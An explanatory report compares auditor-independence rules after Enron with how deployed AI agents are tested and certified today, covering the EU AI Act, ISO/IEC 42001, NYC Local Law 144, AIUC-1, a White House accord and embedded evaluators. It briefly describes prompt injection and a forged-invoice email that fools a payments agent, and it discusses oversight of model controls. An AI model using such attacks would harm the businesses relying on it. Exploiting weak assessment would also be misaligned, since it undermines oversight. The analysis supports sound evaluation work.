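# Conflicts of Interest When AI Deployers Evaluate and Certify Their Own Agents

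## Self-review threats and the independence rules written after Enron

A conflict of interest exists when the person judging something gains from a particular verdict or helped make the thing being judged. Companies that deploy AI agents face this problem whenever they assess whether an agent is fit to use. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions toward a goal with limited human supervision.) The people best placed to judge the agent usually built it, work for the company that wants it, or hope to sell that company something else. Financial auditors have faced the same problem for decades, and lawmakers and researchers have paid it close attention, especially since the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001.

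A bank might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, checks the account number against the supplier's record, and pays if the sum is under a limit. Larger sums go to a clerk. Before the bank uses the agent on real accounts, and at intervals afterwards, someone has to test whether a forged invoice can get it to pay. The team that built the agent could do the testing, or a separate team in the bank that reports to different managers, such as internal audit. The bank could also hire an outside firm. Alternatively, someone other than the bank could choose and pay the outside firm, such as a regulator or a fund to which all banks contribute.

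The developer is the company that builds an AI model or agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use. The bank is the deployer. If its own engineers built the agent around a model bought from an AI company, the bank is also the agent's developer, and the AI company is the model's developer. The assessor, who may work inside or outside the deployer, evaluates the agent or its controls and reports a conclusion. The certifier issues a certificate based on an assessment. One firm may do both jobs, but a certifier may also rely on the assessor's file without examining the agent. A certifier that is paid only when it grants a certificate has its own conflict of interest, even if the assessor was honest.

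### Five threats

Accountants have a worked-out vocabulary for what can go wrong here. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the profession's international ethics code, sorts threats into five categories:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest will improperly influence the accountant's judgement or behaviour.
- Self-review: the accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, while relying on it for the judgement they have to make now.
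- Advocacy: the accountant will push a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers.
- Familiarity: after a long or close relationship, the accountant will be too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure will deter the accountant from acting objectively.

One set of facts can create several of these threats at once. Self-interest and self-review matter most for AI agents. They are different faults, though people often call both "marking your own homework".

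Suppose the bank's engineers assumed that suppliers change their bank details only through a password-protected portal. They built the agent on that assumption and will write their tests on it too, so no test sends the agent a new account number in the body of an email. Even if the engineers are scrupulous and have no bonus that depends on the launch, the forged invoice gets past them because they don't test for situations they didn't think of when building the agent. IESBA's code notes that bias may be conscious or unconscious, and it lists several kinds that would produce this result without any dishonesty, including confirmation bias, overconfidence and selective perception.

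The bank could instead pay an outside firm to do the testing. The firm's tester, who has never heard of the portal, would send the email on the first afternoon, and the money would be transferred. This removes the self-review problem, but the bank's head of payments, who also signs off next year's contract with the firm, would prefer the report to call the finding a minor issue. The tester therefore has a reason to understate the problem despite knowing exactly what is wrong.

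These two problems need different remedies, and a rule that fixes one may not fix the other. Self-review calls for an assessor who did not make the thing being assessed. Changing who pays the engineers would not make them any more likely to notice the email. The outside firm can already see the fault, but it needs protection from whoever pays it. That protection could be a different appointer, a limit on how much of the firm's income comes from one client, or a contract the bank cannot end over an unwelcome report.

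The separate internal team is harder to classify. Its members did not write the agent, so they are more likely to think of the email. But IESBA's definition of a self-review threat also covers work by "another individual within the accountant's firm or employing organization", presumably because colleagues share assumptions and find it awkward to overturn each other's work. The bank also pays the team's salaries, and the head of payments may outrank its manager, which creates self-interest and intimidation threats. A firm appointed by someone other than the bank can still have a conflict. If it advised the bank on the agent's payment limits two years earlier, it faces a self-review threat regardless of who pays it. The appointer can also have an interest in the result, as an insurer does when it is keen to sell the bank a policy.

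The code allows accountants to work under some threats, but they must identify each one and judge whether it is at an acceptable level, meaning a level at which a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that they are complying with the code's principles. If it is not, they must eliminate the interest or relationship that causes the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work. Under the code, some threats leave only the last option, because their cause cannot be eliminated and no safeguard can reduce them enough.

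### Independence in fact and in appearance

That imagined third party also appears in the definition of independence, which has two parts. Independence in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, is a mental state in which the assessor reaches a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. In the US, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, quoted by JD Supra, requires auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance".

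An auditor's apparent independence may not match its actual state of mind. An auditor with a huge consulting contract may judge the accounts fairly, and one with no visible ties may be biased. Appearance still matters because audits serve people who cannot observe the auditor's work. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), in a passage that the SEC cites in its own rule-making, the Supreme Court said that accurate accounts are not enough because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". Regulators also cannot inspect a state of mind, but they can check records of fees, contracts, job moves and years of service. Nearly every rule described below therefore governs these recorded ties, in the hope of making auditors impartial.

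### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, based in Houston, was the seventh-largest US corporation by revenue in 2000 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, according to a Congressional Research Service chronology (Anderson, *Enron*, 2003). Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen also did extensive internal auditing and consulting for Enron, a combination that Enron called "an integrated audit".

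The fees appear in a report by the U.S. Senate (2002), whose investigations subcommittee examined the part played by Enron's directors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, or a million dollars a week: about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Consulting had overtaken auditing for the first time the year before. (The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* gave a somewhat lower total, $47.5 million.)

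Some of that money paid for advice on the transactions that later sank the company. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships named LJM, which bought assets from Enron and so helped it move debt off its books and report higher earnings. Another Enron employee owned a similar vehicle, Chewco. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco, on top of its regular audit fees. It also advised on the Raptors, a set of entities that were meant to protect Enron against investment losses and that relied heavily on Enron's own shares. Andersen had advocated the accounting method Enron used for the Raptors. It later decided that the method violated generally accepted accounting principles, and the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion in October 2001. Andersen's auditors faced a self-review threat because catching the error earlier would have required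 them to overrule their own firm's advice.

The evidence of self-interest is different, because it shows that Andersen's partners saw the danger and carried on. In 1999 and 2000 the firm's internal risk analysis put Enron in its "Maximum" category. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, wrote on his notes for a February 1999 briefing of Enron's audit committee (the board committee that oversees the accounts and the auditor): "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and earnings that one email summed up as "intelligent gambling", and decided to keep it. The fees Andersen could expect from staying on, perhaps $100 million, were a primary consideration, according to CNN Money (2002). The following month Andersen removed a senior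 partner, Carl Bass, from his Enron oversight role because Enron asked it to, which looks like intimidation.

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress, "I do not believe the fees we received compromised our independence." CFO reported his argument that Enron brought in only a fraction of 1% of the firm's fees. This is a fair point about the firm as a whole, but a weaker one about the people doing the audit, since a partner who heads the team for one giant client has far more to lose than the firm does if that client leaves.

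Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, defended the integrated audit. He argued that the company benefited from having Andersen involved day to day and helping to design its most complex transactions from the start. An assessor who knows the system well does have an advantage, and any bank whose own engineers offer to test its payments agent can make the same argument. Michael Sutton, a former SEC chief accountant, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea" at the subcommittee's hearing. Jaedicke also weakened his own case there. Asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long".

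It is hard to tell from a single case how much each fault contributed. The partners' private misgivings suggest that by 2001 they saw at least some of the problems, which points to money and pressure. The Raptor accounting suggests that on at least one large question they had convinced themselves that a wrong answer was right. Enron's own investigating committee concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). Within days Berardino announced that the firm had stopped taking certain consulting and outsourcing work from public companies, telling CNN Money (2002) that this was needed to rebuild public confidence. Prosecutors still indicted Andersen over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm went out of business, leaving 28,000 employees without work by the Levin Center's count.

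### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose second title deals with auditor independence. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies.

Section 201 bars an audit firm from providing certain non-audit services (anything besides the audit) to a company while auditing it. The Act names eight groups of services and lets the Board add others by regulation. The ban applies regardless of the size of the fee, but a firm may still design financial systems for companies it does not audit. The Board may grant exemptions case by case, subject to SEC review. The European Union later drew up a longer list, discussed below.

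| Type of service | Barred by Sarbanes-Oxley, section 201 | Barred by EU Regulation 537/2014, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Bookkeeping and other services related to the accounting records or financial statements | Bookkeeping, preparing accounting records and financial statements, payroll |
| Systems and controls | Design and implementation of financial information systems | The same, plus internal control and risk management procedures for financial information |
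| Valuation | Appraisals, valuations, fairness opinions, contribution-in-kind reports; actuarial services | Valuations, including those connected with actuarial or litigation support services |
| Internal audit | Outsourced internal audit | Services related to the internal audit function |
| Management | Management functions | Any part in management or decision-making |
| Human resources | Human resources | Recruiting managers who can influence the accounts; organisation design; cost control |
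| Legal | Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | General counsel, negotiating for the client, advocacy in litigation |
| Finance | Broker, dealer, investment adviser and investment banking services | Promoting, dealing in or underwriting the client's shares; services linked to its financing, capital structure and investment strategy |
| Tax | None by name; the audit committee may approve tax services | Tax forms, payroll tax, customs duties, tax calculation and tax advice, among others |

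Most of the prohibitions on the American list address self-review. An audit firm that kept a client's books, built its accounting system or valued its assets would later be auditing its own work. Brokerage and legal work mainly create an advocacy threat. The list addresses self-interest only indirectly, by removing some of the income at stake, and it does not restrict the audit fee, which at Enron was about $25 million a year.

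Section 202 requires the client's audit committee to approve in advance every service the auditor may still provide, including the audit, and requires the company to disclose approvals of non-audit work to investors in its periodic reports. The committee may delegate approval to one or more of its independent directors, who then report their decisions to the full committee. Non-audit services do not need advance approval if they meet three conditions: they total no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, the company did not recognise them as non-audit services when it engaged the firm, and someone promptly brings them to the committee, which approves them before the audit ends. The 5% limit applies only to this exception for oversights, and Sarbanes-Oxley sets no overall ceiling on non-audit fees.

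Section 203 requires audit partners to rotate but lets the company keep the same audit firm. A firm may not audit a company if the lead partner, or the partner responsible for reviewing the audit, has performed audit services for that company in each of its five previous fiscal years. The rule addresses the partner's familiarity with the client and individual stake in it.

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers auditors who go to work for a client. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Lawyers call this a cooling-off period. The Act does not forbid the person to take the job within that year, but the firm loses the engagement if they do.

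Congress ordered a study of mandatory audit firm rotation rather than requiring it. Section 207 gave the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office, a year to study and report on the potential effects of limiting how many years a firm may audit the same company.

Section 208 then gave the SEC 180 days to write detailed regulations, which it did in January 2003 in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* reported that the SEC was preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts. It also reported that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, thought the Oversight Board could revise or drop ethics rules it had adopted as a stopgap more than twenty years earlier. Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*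 reports that Hohl disputes that the aim is to relax the requirements. New guidance can change how the SEC interprets its regulations, but only Congress can amend the Act.

### What EU Regulation 537/2014 requires

The European Union's *Regulation 2014/537* (2014), usually cited as Regulation 537/2014, came into force on 16 June 2014 and has applied since 17 June 2016. It governs audits of "public-interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. The figures here come from the original 2014 text, which lets member states set stricter limits on many points.

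Article 5 lists the barred services shown in the table. The ban applies to every member of the auditor's international network and also covers services to the client's parent company and its subsidiaries within the Union. It runs from the start of the period under audit until the auditor issues the report, and starts a year earlier for one category. Member states may allow valuations and most of the tax services, but not payroll tax or customs work, if the effect on the accounts is nil or immaterial and the auditor documents the estimate of that effect. Services not on the list still need the audit committee's approval.

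The Regulation's provision on subsidiaries outside the Union treats some services as more dangerous than others. If another firm in the auditor's network provides a listed service to such a subsidiary, the auditor may, for most services, keep the audit by applying safeguards. But the Regulation deems that no safeguard can preserve independence when the other firm takes part in management decisions, keeps the books, or designs financial controls or systems. In all three cases, the auditor would be judging its own network's decisions or work. By analogy, a firm that designed the approval limits on the bank's payments agent could not assess those limits, whatever safeguards it applied.

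Article 4 limits fees in ways that have no direct counterpart in Sarbanes-Oxley. It bars contingent fees, meaning audit fees that depend on the result of the work, and caps non-audit fees. Once an auditor has sold a client permitted non-audit services for three or more consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. If a group paid €10 million, €11 million and €12 million for its audits, the average is €11 million and the cap is €7.7 million. Services required by law do not count toward the cap, and member states may let their regulator exempt a firm for up to two years in exceptional cases. Enron's consulting fees in 2000 were about 108% of its audit fees, though the service bans would have removed some of them before any cap applied.

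The other test in Article 4 covers dependence on one client. When a client supplies more than 15% of the audit firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat and the safeguards with it. The committee must then consider having another auditor review the work before the report is issued. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides on objective grounds whether the firm may continue, for two more years at most. On Berardino's figure, Enron's share would have been well below 15%. Because the test uses the whole firm's fees, it doesn't address a single office's or partner's dependence on a client.

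Article 17 requires companies to change audit firms periodically, a requirement Congress had only asked to have studied. An audit firm may serve the same client for at most ten years and must then wait four years before returning. Member states may set a shorter maximum. They may also extend it to twenty years if the client puts the audit out to public tender, or to twenty-four if it appoints two or more firms to audit jointly. After that, a regulator may exceptionally grant up to two more years. Key audit partners must leave the engagement within seven years of their appointment and may not return for three. The United States limits partners to five years but sets no limit for the firm.

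Under both laws, the company under audit still chooses and pays its auditor. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes the company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. In the EU, the audit committee must run a selection procedure for a new auditor and recommend at least two candidates, stating which it prefers and why, before the shareholders vote. The EU Regulation's preamble acknowledges a potential conflict in a system where "the auditee selects and pays the auditor", and aims to reduce the risk without replacing the system.

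Neither law therefore provides for an auditor like the fourth candidate at the bank, an outside firm that someone else appoints and pays. The closest equivalent is the regulator that oversees auditors. The US Oversight Board gets most of its budget from a levy on public companies in proportion to their market value, and no company can withhold payment because it dislikes an inspection. Congress also barred the Board from funding itself with the fines it collects, which go to scholarships for accounting students. In the EU, audit regulators must have funding free from undue influence by audit firms, and nobody who has carried out audits or worked for an audit firm in the previous three years may run one.

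## Who assesses deployed AI agents today

Little public information exists about who has tested which AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued what the developers of 30 widely used agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. They read documentation, company websites, papers and governance documents, but ran no tests of their own. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

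The researchers chose the 30 agents from a list of 95 candidates. An agent had to carry out complex tasks with little supervision, be a general-purpose product that customers could use without programming skills, and have either a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 automate work inside businesses. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

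The researchers found no public information for 66% of the safety fields for business agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Vendors of business agents mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance certificates and data security. HubSpot, for example, says an outside firm ran penetration tests (simulated attacks) on its Breeze agents, but it hasn't published the methods or results.

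Even a developer that publishes safety results may have tested only the underlying model. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can create faults that the model alone doesn't have. For example, a model that recognises a forged invoice in a chat window may still pay it when it arrives as one of 400 attachments. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy on the AI Agent Index website, only four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

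These counts measure only disclosure, and a developer may test thoroughly but publish nothing. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, such as the bank's payments agent, and there may be many of these. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, though they warn that such estimates are prone to hype. For most of these companies, there is no public record of who, if anyone, checked the agent.

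Few comparisons show how often a developer's reported results hold up when an outsider repeats the test, and the best-known one concerns a model's mathematical ability. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's figure was a real result from an earlier version of the model, probably run with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. But OpenAI chose which result to put in the headline, and a self-interested assessor can do that without reporting anything false. Outsiders can't make this comparison at all for agents whose developers publish no results.

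In a review of academic work on AI auditing, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with auditing a whole AI system, meaning how its parts work together and with their surroundings. Most of the audits in those 58 documents had no external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and developers of the audited system took part in 46.6%. Over half the documents didn't specify an auditor's role.

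The review is better evidence of what researchers consider normal than of how many audits companies have carried out. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, over a third concern healthcare, and the database search dates from November 2024. Researchers seem to consider it normal for the people who built a system to help audit it. Davis and colleagues suggest that one reason is access, since insiders have the data and the model and outsiders often can't get them. In one audit they describe, of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied models and training data, which limited what even the company could examine. A bank that builds an agent on another company's model has the same problem.

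### Who does what under each scheme

The European Union's AI Act and a New York City law on hiring software require some form of assessment. Companies can also buy a certificate for how they manage AI (ISO/IEC 42001) or for a particular agent (AIUC-1). The largest AI companies have also made voluntary promises, some of them to the White House.

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who tests or audits | Who issues the result | Who chooses and pays the assessor |
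|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | EU law and European standards bodies | The developer | The developer, in a signed declaration | The developer uses its own staff |
| EU AI Act, notified body | EU law and European standards bodies | An outside body that a national authority has approved | The outside body issues a certificate and the developer signs a declaration | The developer, in most cases |
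| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards organisations | A certification firm | The same firm | The company that wants the certificate |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The city | An independent auditor | The employer publishes a summary | The employer or the software vendor |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a start-up | AIUC tests; an auditor collects evidence | AIUC | The agent's vendor |
| White House Accord | The companies, within four broad commitments | An internal team and an external auditor | Both report to a committee of the company's board | The AI company |
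| METR at Anthropic | METR, for its own risk assessments | METR | METR publishes a report | Anthropic invites METR and supplies equipment and workspace |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires an assessment before a "high-risk" system goes on the market or into use. High-risk systems include AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The "provider" is responsible for the assessment. This is roughly the developer, meaning whoever builds a system, or has it built, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

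For nearly all the listed uses, Article 43 requires the provider to use internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system against the Act and examines its own technical documentation. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to review this before release, although regulators can demand the documents later and impose fines.

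The Act treats biometric systems, such as face recognition, more strictly. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must assess the system. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and they may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. In most cases the provider still picks and pays the body, so the Act addresses self-review here but leaves much of the self-interest in place. AI in regulated products goes through whatever approval procedure the product already needs.

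The Act's preamble presents the narrow role for outside assessors as suited to an initial phase, given certifiers' experience so far. This reasoning has some merit, because an outside assessor that doesn't understand agents would charge a fee and could miss the forged invoice just as easily as the engineers did.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They do not have to carry out a conformity assessment. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring, must also do their own assessment of the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the regulator.

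These rules probably do not cover the bank's payments agent, because paying suppliers is not a listed use. They would cover an agent that scored people's loan applications. If the bank built that agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer, and the law would allow it to assess its own work. A bank that bought the agent and altered it heavily could also become the provider, but Davis and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how much alteration that takes. They also criticise the Act for giving little guidance on who should carry out audits and what the audits should examine.

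None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU deferred their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, how it assesses risks, and who is responsible for what. The bank's customers would learn from a certificate that the bank has a procedure for testing agents, but not whether an email can fool the payments agent. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser makes the same distinction between the management system and the agent's behaviour in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

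The rules for certifiers are stricter than most others in this field. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all management-system certifiers, which uses much of the accountants' vocabulary for threats to impartiality. Under the older standard, certifiers may not sell management-system consultancy, and they must wait at least two years after carrying out internal audits of a client's system before certifying it. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules.

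As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the assessed company still pays for the assessment. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this as a potential threat to impartiality. It leaves the certifier to manage that threat and does not require anyone else to choose or pay the certifier.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required outside audits in this area longer than any other jurisdiction. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. That would include an AI agent that screens applications. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men,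 the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The city's definition of independence covers both main problems, self-review and financial interest. An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it is employed by or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the audit fee does not disqualify an auditor, and the employer or vendor can choose one known to be lenient.

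A more basic weakness is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit results for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software and others may have concluded that a human makes the real decision, in which case they need no audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart from violations, which is the situation the title calls "null compliance."

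New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had mostly waited for complaints, which job applicants are unlikely to make about software they don't know exists, and it received two in two years.

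### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, covers more of what the bank's customers would want to know than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Its 50 or more requirements cover risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in the material it reads. According to Schellman (2026), an accounting and certification firm and the scheme's first authorised auditor, certification involves thousands of simulated attacks based on real incidents. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which is an advantage over a yearly audit because an agent can change whenever its vendor updates the model.

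AIUC's conflicts of interest come from its many roles. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies do that for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict at every step. A demanding test might put off vendors that would otherwise pay for certification and buy a policy. Self-review is also a problem, because if AIUC's standard overlooks a way of attacking an agent, its testers may well overlook it for the same reason.

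The founders reply that their insurance business creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, since an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay claims on it, which should encourage careful testing. Neither a financial auditor nor a New York bias auditor normally pays when a client's customers lose money, except perhaps after a lawsuit.

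The incentive is weaker if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, if many certified vendors never buy a policy, or if the policies exclude the worst losses. Claims also arrive later than fees, and a young company that needs to grow may care more about this year's sales. The incentive doesn't cover harm for which nobody can make a claim. AIUC would eventually learn from losses what its standard had missed, but only after some customers had suffered them.

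The vendor also chooses the auditor, as a company under financial audit does, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The certificate the bank sees on a vendor's website might cover a version of the agent that can't make payments. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. In some parts of the standard, such as safety and effects on society, a vendor can meet requirements with documents alone.

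Schellman may have a smaller conflict of interest. According to its announcement, it provides evidence collection, reporting and "certification guidance". Guidance that only explains the process is harmless. But if Schellman tells a vendor how to fix its controls, it would later be reporting on its own advice, which is the kind of overlap that ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to prevent. Schellman also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and sells AI red teaming (simulated attacks on a client's systems), so it could earn several fees from one client.

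### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in whose place later White House statements list SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

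- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees all this work and receives reports from the other three layers.

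The structure resembles the one in corporate finance, where internal audit, external audit and an audit committee do much the same jobs, though Enron had all three and they did not prevent its accounting fraud.

The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration added deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the fourth layer is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's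 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. Because the companies will set those standards themselves, an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its own weak standards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might help.

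Internal teams can also be overruled. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about the cybersecurity of its models months before an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives pressing for faster testing. If the report is accurate, the staff saw the danger but lacked the power to act on it, so the fault lay in pressure from executives rather than self-review. A board committee that hears directly from the internal team could help here if its members are willing to delay a product.

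The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, so it doesn't cover the bank. If every signatory keeps its promises, the bank will get a better-checked model, but it will still have to find someone to test the payments agent.

### Evaluators with inside access

Some AI companies have gone further and let outside evaluators work almost like employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the equipment and workspace. This does much to solve the access problem that keeps so many audits in-house.

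Publishing its findings tests an assessor's independence. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early trial of these terms, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

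That may well be true, and financial auditors also keep their working papers private when they publish an opinion. But their readers can rely on detailed accounting standards and on a regulator that inspects the files, while METR's readers have neither. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used that right at the top of the report. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no way to know how much was missing.

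A month before the arrangement began, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants call this a familiarity threat, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under their standard. Gyges also argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and the terms announced in October don't seem to change that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

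Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is hard to apply, even for Anthropic. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when companies trust the model it is evaluating. An audit firm that had a similar partnership with a client it audits would probably violate the SEC's rules.

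OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now works inside both companies. It would keep some access to frontier models if either one shut it out, so it is slightly freer to displease them than an evaluator with a single host.

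## What economic and statistical models predict

An outside check on an AI agent is useful only if the assessor finds the fault and then reports it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor does both, as the market judges that chance. It is one of the two most cited definitions in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*. As a formula:

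audit quality = chance of finding the fault × chance of reporting it once found

Self-review mostly lowers the chance of finding a fault, while self-interest mostly lowers the chance of reporting it. Suppose a forged invoice can fool a bank's payments agent. If an outside firm has an 80% chance of discovering this but would report it only half the time, the chance that the fault reaches the report is 40%. The engineers who built the agent might report everything they find, but if they have only a 20% chance of thinking of that invoice, the fault is less likely to be reported. Economists disagree about whether auditors should also sell consulting largely because it could make auditors more likely to find problems but less likely to report them.

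### What a client is worth

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's explanation of why an auditor might keep quiet, which starts with the cost of getting to know a client. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 on its first assessment of the payments agent because its staff have to learn how the agent works and build a set of test invoices. Repeating the assessment a year later costs only $140,000. If the firm can still charge $200,000, it makes $60,000 a year for as long as it keeps the client. Economists call this profit a quasi-rent.

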